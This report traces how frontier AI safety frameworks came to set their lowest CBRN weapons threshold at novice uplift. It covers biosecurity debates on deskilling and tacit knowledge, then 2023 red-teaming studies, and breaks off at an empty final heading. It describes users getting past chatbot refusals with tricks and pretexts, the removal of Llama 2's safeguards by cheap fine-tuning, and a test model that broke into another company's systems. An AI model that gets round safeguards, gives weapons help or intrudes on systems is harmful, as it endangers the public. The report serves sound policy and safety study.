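# How Frontier Safety Frameworks Came to Set Their Lowest Weapons Tier at Novice Uplift

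## What is a weapons tier, and who counts as a novice?

A frontier safety framework is a policy published by a developer of frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. It lists the dangerous abilities the developer watches for and the safeguards it will add if a model acquires them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published its framework in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. The three frameworks cover dangers such as hacking and AI systems that speed up AI research. Each also covers help with weapons, usually under the heading CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

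A weapons tier is one step on the scale for that last danger. The field's term for this is a capability threshold, a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards or further assessment once reached. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes other ways to set thresholds. One is the computing power used to train a model, which is easy to count but only loosely tied to danger. Another is the likelihood of a disaster, which measures the danger directly but which nobody can yet estimate reliably. Ability is a compromise between the two, because testers can measure it and it tracks harm better than computing power does.

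### From a test result to a duty

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first write a threat model, which describes how a model's help could lead to severe harm, and derive thresholds from it. Before a release, they run automated tests, each with a preset score indicating that the model may have crossed a threshold. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could extract, and treat the result as a lower bound.

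The scores then go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence such as laboratory studies or probing by human experts. If the model has reached the level OpenAI calls High, the company must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. If it has reached Critical, the next level up, the company must also have sufficient safeguards in place during development. Executives make the final decision, overseen by a committee of the board.

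Deciding which safeguards a score calls for therefore takes a good deal of judgement, which can lean towards caution. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document written to meet Californian and European law, that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A model can therefore be placed at a weapons tier without anyone having shown that it helps a novice.

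The duty to add safeguards can also start before a company has firmly decided whether a model has reached a tier. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company decided on 7 August that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking, and it began requiring monitoring for all use of Astra with tools. The firm finding came on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

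Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, which are capability thresholds tied to severe harm. Staff set an alert threshold slightly below each one, in case a model reaches the level before the next round of testing. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff judge how close it is to the Critical Capability Level and draw up a response plan, which in most cases means safeguards. If a model has reached the level itself, general release also requires a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptably low.

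These commitments vary in how binding they are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company declines to promise the industry-wide measures on its own. For help to novices, its plans and recommendations are nearly the same. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards, which include automated filters on what the model reads and writes. It expects to meet its own recommendation but offers no guarantee against attackers who adapt. OpenAI and Google also allow themselves to consider what rival models already offer when they decide how much protection is enough.

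### The five parts of a threshold

Most weapons thresholds run to a sentence or two, and small changes in the sentence matter. An invented example has all the usual parts:

> Compared with the internet of 2023, the model significantly helps a person with a science degree and no weapons training who wants to produce and release a known biological agent that could kill thousands.

The actor is the person with the degree, and the level of help is "significant". The baseline is the internet of 2023, meaning the resources the developer assumes an attacker has without the model. Developers call the gain over this baseline "uplift". The task is to produce and release a known agent, and the harm is thousands of deaths.

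The threshold is higher if it is defined by help to "anyone" rather than to a person with a degree. The model must then also supply what the degree would have taught, so models will reach the threshold later. It is lower if the person is a virologist, because a specialist lacks only a few pieces of the necessary knowledge. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) used this order for known weapons, rating help to experts as Medium, help to people with basic training as High, and help to anyone as Critical.

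The task can reverse that order. The same 2023 document places help to experts at Medium for a known weapon, High for a new one and Critical for a highly dangerous new one. An expert tier is a threshold about help to trained specialists or well-resourced teams. Such tiers mostly sit above novice tiers because they usually concern a weapon that does not yet exist, and even a specialist needs a great deal of help to make one. Tasks also differ in length. Advice on one laboratory procedure is easier to give than help all the way from obtaining materials to release, and the Frontier Model Forum cautions that information alone may not get a person past practical obstacles such as access to a laboratory.

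The degree of help is the vaguest part. Uplift could mean the difference between an attacker's chance of success with the model and with the baseline alone, or it could mean the ratio of the two. In a made-up example, 1 in 10,000 would-be attackers would succeed using the internet and 5 in 10,000 using the model. The model multiplies the chance by five but raises it by only 0.04 percentage points, so a developer could call the same result significant or negligible. The companies write "significant", "meaningful" or "material" and leave the rest to judgement. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that OpenAI's High threshold leaves open whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them.

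The frameworks use similar wording but different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Google compares its models with a world without generative AI, while Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research and tools. The choice matters more each year because a baseline that keeps being updated compares each new model only with the last one. A series of small improvements might then never reach the threshold, even though novices with access to all the models have become far more dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as a shifting goalpost. It also doubts that a fixed year will work in the long run, since the surrounding risks change too, and it does not settle which baseline to use.

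The trigger also depends on the size of the harm, because a weaker model may be enough for a smaller attack. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its governance framework also covers risks such as single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. In April 2026, Google added a "Tracked Capability Level" for CBRN that covers the same actors as its main threshold, but for attacks that cause "significant but not severe" harm.

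### The ladder of actors

The actors in these sentences fall roughly into five groups, which differ in skill, in resources and in whether a government stands behind them.

| Actor | Skill | Money and staff | State backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | No scientific training | Usually little | No |
| Person with a science degree | Basic technical training | Usually little | No |
| Trained specialist | Doctorate or similar in a relevant field | Varies | No |
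| Funded team | Several trained specialists | Up to millions of dollars | Possible |
| State programme | Teams of experts | Moderate to very large | Yes |

The frameworks mostly use "novice" for the people in the second row, though the word suggests the first. A novice is a person with no weapons expertise and at most basic technical training. OpenAI applies the word to anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and its 2023 example was an introductory undergraduate biology course. Anthropic's example is an undergraduate STEM degree. A single course is less training than a degree, and biology and engineering degrees differ even more, but all of these people have learned things that most of the public has not. A model that could guide a biology graduate to a working weapon would cross the novice threshold even if it left an accountant stuck at the first step. OpenAI's 2023 scale explicitly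 separated the general public from novices by placing "anyone" a full level above people with basic training, and Microsoft still distinguishes low-skilled actors from people with a science education.

The table also simplifies the groups, because attackers with more skill do not always have more money. Google writes of "low to medium resourced actors" and does not mention their skill, so its threshold includes an unemployed microbiologist working in a garage, who lacks money but is not a novice. Anthropic's 2025 wording, as the Frontier Model Forum records it, assumed attackers with funding and up to a year to spend but no specialised expertise at the start, such as a wealthy sect with no scientists among its members. The Forum groups both companies under a single "non-expert uplift" threshold, which is a fair summary, although their thresholds would cover different people.

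State backing is a separate factor, because a government can run a programme in its own laboratories without fear of arrest. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for help to moderately resourced state programmes. Its 2026 policy describes the upper-tier attacker by resources and training, such as a team with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading universities. Such a team might or might not work for a state.

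### The lowest level and the entry tier

In this report, the entry tier is the lowest weapons threshold that triggers added safeguards, which is often not a framework's lowest named level. OpenAI's 2023 scale ran from Low to Critical, but the company allowed itself to deploy any model whose score after safeguards was Medium or below. Medium covered help to experts with known weapons, which OpenAI would record but which did not block release. The bar to release began at High, which covered help to novices. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the names Low and Medium because they had played no operational part.

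OpenAI brought back a lower level in 2026. Its governance framework has a Tier 1 for CBRN that includes minor help to experts, below a Tier 2 that repeats the novice threshold. But the required safeguards still start with novices under the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A reader who looked only at the lowest tier would wrongly conclude that the safeguards start with experts.

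Google's case is less clear-cut. Its new Tracked Capability Level brings safeguards and a review before release, in proportion to the lesser harm, but not the safety case. On a strict reading, this level is now Google's entry tier, and the older Critical Capability Level is the next one up. Both levels concern the same actors, so the change affects how much harm counts but leaves open the same question about who the attacker is.

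### The main versions, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic (2026) and Google both publish dated lists of their framework versions. Anthropic's version 3.4, from July 2026, appears to have still been current in early December, and the last version on Google's list is 3.1, from April 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework for reasons related to hacking and to a model that had broken into another company's systems during testing. OpenAI still applied the April 2025 version to Astra in September and appears not to have replaced it by early December. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also had frameworks by May 2025.

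- 19 September 2023: Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 1.0
- 18 December 2023: OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*
- 17 May 2024: Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 1.0
- 15 October 2024: Anthropic, version 2.0
- 4 February 2025: Google DeepMind, version 2.0
- 31 March 2025: Anthropic, version 2.1
- 15 April 2025: OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2
- 14 May 2025: Anthropic, version 2.2
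- 22 September 2025: Google DeepMind, version 3.0
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic, version 3.0, with small revisions on 2 April (3.1) and 29 April (3.2)
- 17 April 2026: Google, version 3.1
- 26 May 2026: Anthropic, version 3.3
- 28 May 2026: OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*
- 8 July 2026: Anthropic, version 3.4

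## What did biosecurity experts say about amateurs before chatbots?

The attacker in these thresholds, someone with a little science education and no weapons training, was familiar long before AI companies wrote frameworks. In 2011 Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, told members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, that terrorists could make a crude but effective one with cheap equipment and "college-level chemistry and biology". Other American politicians described different attackers. Bill Frist, a Senate majority leader, had warned of "a few technicians of middling skill". The former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent, who chaired a commission on weapons of mass destruction, described a small team with graduate training in several fields. In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) collected these warnings as examples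 of what they considered a misleading story about biotechnology.

From about 2000 to 2022, specialists argued over whether deskilling was enabling people outside professional laboratories to make biological weapons. Deskilling is the process by which tools and services reduce the skill a task requires.

### The case that biology was getting easier

In a 2003 article for the journal *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*, Rob Carlson, a physicist turned biotechnology industry analyst, charted the rising productivity and falling cost of DNA synthesis, the manufacture of genetic material to order. He called the spread of skills inevitable and wrote that the home molecular laboratory was not far off. But his 2005 magazine article on furnishing a laboratory from online auctions warned readers that the equipment takes practice and that "instant bioterrorism is likely beyond your reach", as quoted in Fight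 Aging!'s *The Era of Garage Biotech*.

The standard example was the infectious poliovirus that researchers at the State University of New York made in 2002 from its published genetic sequence and commercially bought materials. The work took three years, but a year later another group made a virus of similar genetic length in two weeks. Christopher Chyba, then co-director of a security research centre at Stanford University, and Alex Greninger pointed out this change in *Biotechnology and Bioterrorism* (2004). They concluded that biotechnology would put more destructive power in the hands of "smaller groups of the technically competent". They meant people skilled enough to use what the scientific community published, which leaves out most of the public and probably most science graduates.

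Chyba went further in a 2006 article, *Biotechnology and the Challenge to Arms Control*. He argued that laboratory procedures were becoming "black-boxed", so that people could use them with less and less practical knowledge of what happened inside. He compared this to computing, where "script kiddies" launch attacks with code that better programmers have posted online. Biology might one day have its own script kiddies, who would follow the published steps of real researchers. But he wrote that biological hackers in 2006 "would still need to be sophisticated scientists".

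Other versions of the argument also concerned what might become possible more than what already was. Gerald Epstein and three co-authors predicted in 2007 that within ten years it might be easier to synthesise almost any disease-causing virus than to obtain it some other way, but they did not suggest that people with basic training would be among the first to do so. In 2009, Gautam Mukunda, Kenneth Oye and Scott Mohr wrote about synthetic biology, a field that aims to make living things easier to engineer. They described its programme as a "sustained, well-funded assault" on the need for hands-on knowledge, which was one of the main barriers to biological weapons. They were describing what the field was trying to do, and much of it had yet to work.

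The US National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) offered a more systematic framework, which was meant to identify the bottlenecks and barriers whose removal would change how worried analysts should be about a technology. According to The Pine Tree's *Synthetic Biology Could Expand the Possibility of Creating New Weapons*, a news summary, the committee considered how easy each technology was to use, how hard it would be to produce an effective weapon, and what expertise and resources an attack would take. Ease of use was only one of these factors, and a technology could become much easier to use without making an effective weapon easy to produce. The report concluded that synthetic biology "expands the possibilities for creating new weapons" and shortens the time needed to engineer harmful organisms (quoted in JD Supra, 2018).

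### Counting the people with the skill

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to put a number on the people who could already assemble a virus. In testimony to Congress, Esvelt (2021), in *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, started from more than two million people worldwide who had earned doctorates in the life sciences or bioengineering over 30 years. He assumed that one in twenty had trained in a relevant laboratory technique, and that one in twenty of those was practised enough to follow an assembly protocol:

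> 2,000,000 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 5,000

A year later he reached a figure six times as large by another route. Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, began with about 2,500 American doctorates in virology over 20 years and added at least three times as many scientists from other fields who also work with viruses. Since the United States trains about a third of such scientists, he multiplied the total by three:

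> 2,500 × 4 × 3 = 30,000

Both results depend heavily on guesses. The first would be 800 if each fraction were one in fifty, and 20,000 if each were one in ten. Esvelt's summary of the 2022 paper uses a more cautious figure of over 1,000. All these numbers are estimates of how many people could produce a virus in a laboratory, but Esvelt wrote that nobody had yet credibly identified a virus likely to start a new pandemic. He therefore wanted governments to stop funding research that might identify one.

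The people Esvelt counted also have doctorates. He thought a comparable number of technicians and students might have the skill, but his argument reached true novices only by considering how techniques spread over time. He estimated that other laboratories typically reproduced an advance within a year, undergraduates and others with moderate skills after five years, and high-school students after 12 or 13. This is the most precise version of the deskilling argument, though an average over past advances is weak evidence about whether a particular difficult technique will follow the same path.

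The number of people with biological skills does not measure how many want to kill. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

### Tacit knowledge

The main reply to all this was that much of what a biologist knows is tacit knowledge, practical skill that is gained by doing and is hard to convey in written instructions. Kathleen Vogel, a scholar then at Cornell University, interviewed the researchers who had made the poliovirus. She found that one of the hardest steps depended on skill they had built up over years, and that published protocols did not show how difficult it was. Someone with the sequence, the purchased DNA and a copy of the paper would still have lacked this essential skill.

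Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University came to a similar view through an oral history of the American and Soviet weapons programmes, which she describes in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. She thinks analysts have borrowed a framework from nuclear weapons, where the main difficulty is getting scarce material. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary of her position, the obstacle in biology is acquiring the knowledge.

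Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best example is a Soviet anthrax weapon that an institute in Russia designed and a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had to produce. According to her paper, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, the factory had samples, extensive protocols and the support of a superpower, but still took five years to produce the weapon. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only after scientists from the Russian institute came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to local equipment, expertise and environment took years of further testing.

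Some of this knowledge is held collectively. Specialists who have worked together can do things that no single member of the team fully understands, and they tend to lose that ability when they separate. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that members of secret programmes learn badly, because the measures that hide their work from police or inspectors also keep them from sharing what they know. She and Vogel argued that even a recruited team of first-rate scientists would have to adapt its methods to a new place, and that its members might refuse to cooperate.

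Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, weighed the two positions in *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?* (2011) and found that deskilling was real but uneven. Undergraduates and even advanced high-school students could use a few standard techniques of genetic engineering, but the harder stages of making a virus still called for rare skills. An attacker would also have to get every stage right, and someone working in hiding might not have time to fail and try again. Tucker pointed out that earlier forecasts of amateurs adopting a new technology had failed. From the 1920s to the 1950s, promoters of radiation and chemicals for breeding plants promised that amateur gardeners would soon use them, which never happened. He left the larger question open and asked for studies of why some procedures become easy and others do not.

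Jefferson and her colleagues at King's College London were more sceptical. They identified five "myths", including the belief that synthetic biology was reducing the skill terrorists would need to work in the field, though they said that calling a belief a myth did not mean it was false. They drew on years of attending meetings of scientists and security officials, a review of documents, and a workshop with 23 specialists. Workshop participants compared biology to aircraft manufacture, where engineers build planes systematically from well-understood parts, but a member of the public still could not build and fly one.

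They also looked at what beginners did in practice. At iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams engineer living cells, undergraduates usually had considerable help from senior academics. Students already trained in biology tended to do the laboratory work, and one student who had hoped to learn it gave up after a few weeks for lack of time. In amateur laboratories, people struggled with basic liquid handling. The more sophisticated amateur projects mostly came from trained biologists working in their spare time.

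One of the group's arguments has held up less well. They observed that the price of gene synthesis had stopped falling in about 2008, but Esvelt wrote in 2021 that it had fallen a thousandfold since 2002. However, cheaper DNA removes only the cost barrier, which the group had never considered the most important one.

They also noticed that scientists and security officials were reinforcing each other's claims. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a companion paper, describes how synthetic biologists promoted deskilling and governments feared it. Scientists seeking money for the field had an incentive to say that anyone would soon be able to engineer biology, and officials who believed them had reason to worry.

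James Revill and Catherine Jefferson, whose work the King's group drew on, took a middle position, holding that information technology had already partly eroded some tacit knowledge. Video is one example. Tucker cited a journal that had filmed laboratory techniques since 2006 as evidence that written protocols leave out important details, but the films also show that researchers can record some of those details.

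### What Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters showed

Jefferson and her colleagues counted only three confirmed attempts by terrorists to use biological agents against people. In 1984 the Rajneesh cult contaminated salad bars in Oregon to keep voters away from an election, making people ill but killing nobody. Experts arguing about what amateurs could do have relied mostly on the other two cases, the attempt by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the one by whoever posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001.

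Aum was far better equipped than the lone amateur described in the warnings. It had thousands of members and, by outside estimates, hundreds of millions of dollars or more in assets, although how much money and how many staff it devoted to weapons is less certain. Seiichi Endo, a virologist with graduate training, started its biological programme in 1990 with a small team. They had a 200-square-metre laboratory, professional equipment and a large scientific library. The cult tried repeatedly to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax but caused no known disease. Its anthrax was a generally harmless vaccine strain, and it never mastered spraying.

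The chemical programme was larger. Aum put dozens of people to work on it and built a factory to produce the nerve agent sarin by the tonne, but the factory never ran as planned. Members hurriedly made a smaller batch for the March 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed at least 13 people and injured thousands. The programme therefore fell far short of its aims but did not fail in the way the biological one did.

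Sceptics see Aum as proof that money and equipment are not enough to make a weapon. Jefferson and her colleagues judged that the cult had not taken even the first substantive step towards an effective biological weapon. But for Esvelt, Endo's career showed that some people with scientific training want to commit mass murder, and he thought that someone with Endo's education and resources could now obtain viruses that the cult could not.

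The two errors in the anthrax programme may also have had different remedies. A knowledgeable adviser might have recognised that the strain was wrong. Advice would have helped less with learning to spread an agent, which required engineering and repeated tests. Chyba had already noted that this stage might matter less for a contagious disease, so Aum's second failure may be less relevant to contagious weapons. Aum was also not a group of novices. If a graduate-trained virologist with ample funds could fail this badly, an undergraduate working alone in the 1990s would presumably have done worse.

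The anthrax letters, which caused at least 22 infections and five deaths, suggest that the threat came from people inside laboratories. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the army's own biodefence laboratory, had sent them alone. Ivins had died in 2008, before any trial, and a National Academies panel reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence by itself could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the department was right, the deadliest biological attack in modern American history was the work of a specialist with years of practice and legitimate access to the material, who would have learned little from a library or a chatbot. American lawmakers had acted on the risk from insiders before anyone named Ivins. *Regulating Biotechnology in the Age of Homeland Security* (Reppy, 2003) describes how legislation to restrict access to dangerous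 agents and screen laboratory staff soon followed the letters.

### Is inexperience a weak barrier?

The argument over tacit knowledge resumed in October 2026, when staff at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that Esvelt co-founded, disputed the idea that inexperience keeps the public safe. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) and four colleagues drew on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to object to treating all practical skills as one category. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to run a whole protocol in weeks to months, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only the foundational skills.

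To show that those skills are common, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter iGEM each year. Jefferson and her colleagues had used the same competition to show how hard the work was. Both readings can be right, because iGEM shows that many young people can acquire laboratory skills when an institution gives them equipment, teachers and a team. An attacker working in secret would have to do without most of that. The two groups also roughly agree on how long the skills take to learn. Amateurs cited by the King's group said they needed weeks to learn to handle small volumes of liquid properly, which is a serious obstacle for a hobbyist with a free weekend but not for somebody prepared to spend a year on an attack.

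Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI takes the opposing view in *Tacit Knowledge*, arguing that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship and includes muscle memory and sense memory, which people cannot get from reading. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects more broadly that beginners cannot tell whether the advice they receive is wrong, and that an agent in a laboratory must still go through several more stages, each with its own skills, before it is a weapon.

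SecureBio is more convincing than its critics on basic technique, because it estimates a short learning time and the critics' own examples support it. Its conclusion also depends on the claim that basic technique is enough for the simplest path. Outsiders cannot easily check that claim, since a full public demonstration would have to describe the path. The critics' strongest evidence comes from state programmes that wanted large and reliable arsenals, but a person planning a single attack could settle for much less.

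### The assumptions behind a novice threshold

Setting the lowest tier at novice uplift makes sense only if expertise is scarce and information from a model can replace a good part of it. If expertise were common, a model that supplied it would change little.

The first assumption, that knowledge is the bottleneck, comes from the sceptics themselves. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley spent years defending it against officials who worried mainly about materials and equipment. The second comes from the deskilling side, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects it. She sees step-by-step instructions from an AI system as another written protocol, with the same gaps as those that reached Stepnogorsk. Later work complicates both positions. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that incorrect advice from chatbots had also held beginners back in a 2025 trial,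 so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Automated laboratories might reduce the skill a user needs without teaching the user anything, but Turner (2026) cautions in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that a recent demonstration does not establish that novices could do dangerous work this way.

Esvelt's position fits a novice threshold less well than his warnings might suggest. He agreed that good protocols could largely replace tacit knowledge, but he thought thousands of people already had the skill to follow them and lacked only the knowledge of which virus was worth assembling. On that view, the dangerous help is information given to a trained scientist, whereas OpenAI's 2023 scale ranked helping experts with known weapons a level below helping novices.

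The thresholds also describe the attacker as the deskilling warnings did, as a single person who lacks knowledge. They mostly leave out whether that person belongs to a team that can learn together, stay hidden and recover from failure, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers as important as anything an individual knows. She recommends judging a new technology by its effect on the whole course of a weapons programme, using evidence from observing what scientists manage to do with AI tools.

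## How did chatbots come to be seen in 2023 as a help to amateur bioweapon makers?

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked outside specialists to probe it for dangerous behaviour as an adversary would, a practice called red-teaming. Some of them focused on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 made the research quicker, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded in its report on the model's risks, the *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), that such information was most likely to help individuals and non-state actors without "formal scientific training".

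This was an early form of the novice threshold, nine months before OpenAI published a framework, and the evidence for it was thin. The testers were specialists who could check the answers, so they were guessing what an untrained person would gain from them. OpenAI did not publish the number of questions or the times. It also admitted that the answers, especially the long ones, were often vague, impractical or wrong, and that the errors could look persuasive. A beginner may therefore lose weeks to a bad answer that a specialist could reject.

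### An hour with chatbots at MIT

The next test used people with no background in biology. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). "Dual-use" technology can be used for both research and weapons. Esvelt, who had earlier tried to count the scientists able to assemble a virus, conceived the study.

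Three groups of three or four students and instructors had one hour to find out whether chatbots would help them obtain a virus that could start a pandemic. Each group shared one computer, with access to GPT-4 and several other chatbots. The chatbots named four viruses, explained in outline how laboratories make viruses from published genetic sequences, and pointed to detailed protocols. They also suggested people without the skills could pay others to do the laboratory work. Two groups used well-known tricks to get past occasional refusals. The third group presented itself as worried about laboratory accidents and met no refusals.

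The exercise had no control group, and the students could also use search engines on their own devices, so nobody can tell how much of the result came from the chatbots. The students had heard experts discuss biological risks earlier in the course, which gave them an advantage over most of the public. Soice and colleagues based the paper on what the groups reported at the end of the hour, and they described the exercise as qualitative and not as a rigorous experiment. The students did not have time to go through a protocol with a chatbot or try one in a laboratory.

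Soice and colleagues went well beyond this in their conclusion, predicting that chatbots would make pandemic viruses widely accessible, "even to people with little or no laboratory training", as soon as scientists credibly identified such viruses. They did not think any of the four viruses met that condition. Smallpox would certainly cause a pandemic if someone released it, but they judged it out of reach for non-scientists, and they doubted that the other three would spread widely enough. The classroom exercise extended Esvelt's earlier worry about trained scientists to people who had never worked in a laboratory, but it showed only that such people could find the names of viruses and the relevant papers.

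### Sandbrink's two kinds of tool

In the same month, Jonas Sandbrink, a doctoral researcher at the University of Oxford, asked which kinds of AI would help which kinds of attacker. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) distinguished large language models, which learn from text, from what he named biological design tools. These tools learn from biological data, such as protein sequences, and help scientists design new proteins or, perhaps eventually, whole organisms.

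His main claim is that language models mostly increase the number of people who can do harm with biology, while design tools mostly increase the worst harm that anyone can do, which he calls the ceiling. Without either technology, most people cannot obtain a biological agent and only a few actors could cause harm on a large scale. Language models alone would let more people do what those few could already do, while design tools alone would let the few do something worse. With both, the larger group could cause that worse harm too.

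Sandbrink described four ways in which language models might widen access to biological weapons. A model can teach, by combining scattered sources, explaining them at the user's level and raising points the user did not know to ask about. It can help with planning. It can give laboratory instructions and work out why an experiment failed, which might replace some tacit knowledge but not the muscle memory of handling equipment. In the longer term it might direct laboratory robots, so that a small group could do work that once took a large team, which would be harder to keep secret. He added that the belief alone that the work had become easier might lead more people to try it.

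He worried about design tools for other reasons. A sophisticated group might use them to make a pathogen worse than any in nature. States might also find biological weapons more attractive if the tools made the weapons' effects more predictable. He thought terrorism with a designed pathogen was unlikely, because very few people want to commit it and designing one would still take considerable skill, time and resources.

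Sandbrink's historical examples fit the novice threshold less well than his general argument does. He suggested a chatbot might have helped Endo, the virologist who led Aum Shinrikyo's biological work, as well as al-Qaeda's lead scientist and the researchers in Iraq's state programme. They all had scientific training but lacked some particular expertise, so a threshold for people with only basic training would not cover them. Sandbrink did expect future AI laboratory assistants to help non-experts too.

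Sandbrink's distinction matches the one the frameworks later drew. A novice tier concerns wider access to known weapons, while an expert tier usually concerns new and more dangerous ones. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) cited Sandbrink among its sources for a division between "increased access" and "increased novelty". OpenAI chose to test access first because the models of the time were best at pulling together existing information, and it thought help with new threats was unlikely to come before help with access.

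The match is imperfect because Sandbrink classified tools, while the frameworks classify users. A company applies both tiers to the same general-purpose model. Sandbrink expected that language models might one day become the most powerful design tools, and the two kinds of tool have since become less distinct. Transformer reports that Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects people to send biology questions to AI agents, which will run specialised tools and explain the results in plain language. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* covers language models, models trained on genetic and protein sequences, and agents together.

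### Anthropic's warning to the Senate

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that some steps in using biology to cause harm required knowledge that people could not find on Google or in textbooks (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei*, 2023). Anthropic had found that AI systems could supply some of this knowledge, "but incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued, he saw a substantial risk that within two to three years they would supply all the missing pieces unless developers added safeguards. He said this could "greatly widen the range of actors" able to carry out a large-scale biological attack.

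Amodei's claim was stronger than OpenAI's in March. OpenAI had described information that was public but hard to find, so an attacker without GPT-4 could still find it given more time. If a model can supply what only specialists know, it can help people who would otherwise fail no matter how long they searched. Amodei did not say that these people would be novices, and "range of actors" could also include a chemist or a well-funded group with no biologists.

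Anthropic published its own account, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), the next day. It reported that the company and leading biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours over six months testing what harmful biological information its model could produce. The experts used a version without the public product's monitoring. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, though not often in most of the areas they studied, and larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, and could make some new tasks possible. It judged both effects "likely small today" but growing fairly fast.

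The comparison with the internet was a judgement. Anthropic had yet to measure the speed-up against a search engine, which it listed as an important future experiment. As at OpenAI, the people using the model were experts. Anthropic also kept the detailed findings private because it considered them too sensitive to publish, and Amodei offered senators a confidential briefing. That caution is understandable, but it meant outsiders could not examine the basis for the forecast.

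### Removing the safeguards from an open model

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run and alter the model. Meta did so with Llama 2 in 2023. That October, a group from MIT and SecureBio that included Esvelt tested what could happen if someone removed such a model's safeguards. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), the group recruited 17 people from the Boston area, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology.

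The participants played terrorists who wanted to obtain a historical pandemic virus, and the organisers told them to make their intentions obvious. They used two versions of Llama 2 for one to three hours and could search the web for papers the models mentioned. One version had Meta's safeguards. Developers had removed the safeguards from the other, called "Spicy", through extra training that cost about $200. The safeguarded version nearly always refused openly malicious requests, and Spicy nearly always tried to help.

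None of the participants obtained all the information they needed, though one came very close. They wasted much of their time on invented facts and references. When participants missed an important piece of information, the researchers asked Spicy for it and found that Spicy could supply it. The researchers could get through the easiest route in about 30 minutes, but only by recognising and ignoring wrong answers. Novices would struggle to do that, so the researchers' success is weak evidence of what novices could do.

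The study compared a model with safeguards to one without. It showed that removing safeguards was cheap and effective, but not how much the model added to a web search, because no group worked with the internet alone. In the paper, Gopal and colleagues said they were not claiming that the information was unavailable elsewhere. They argued that chatbots make complicated subjects easier to understand, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks easy. Their main concern was future models, and they proposed making developers who release model weights liable for any resulting catastrophes.

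### What the critics found in the citations

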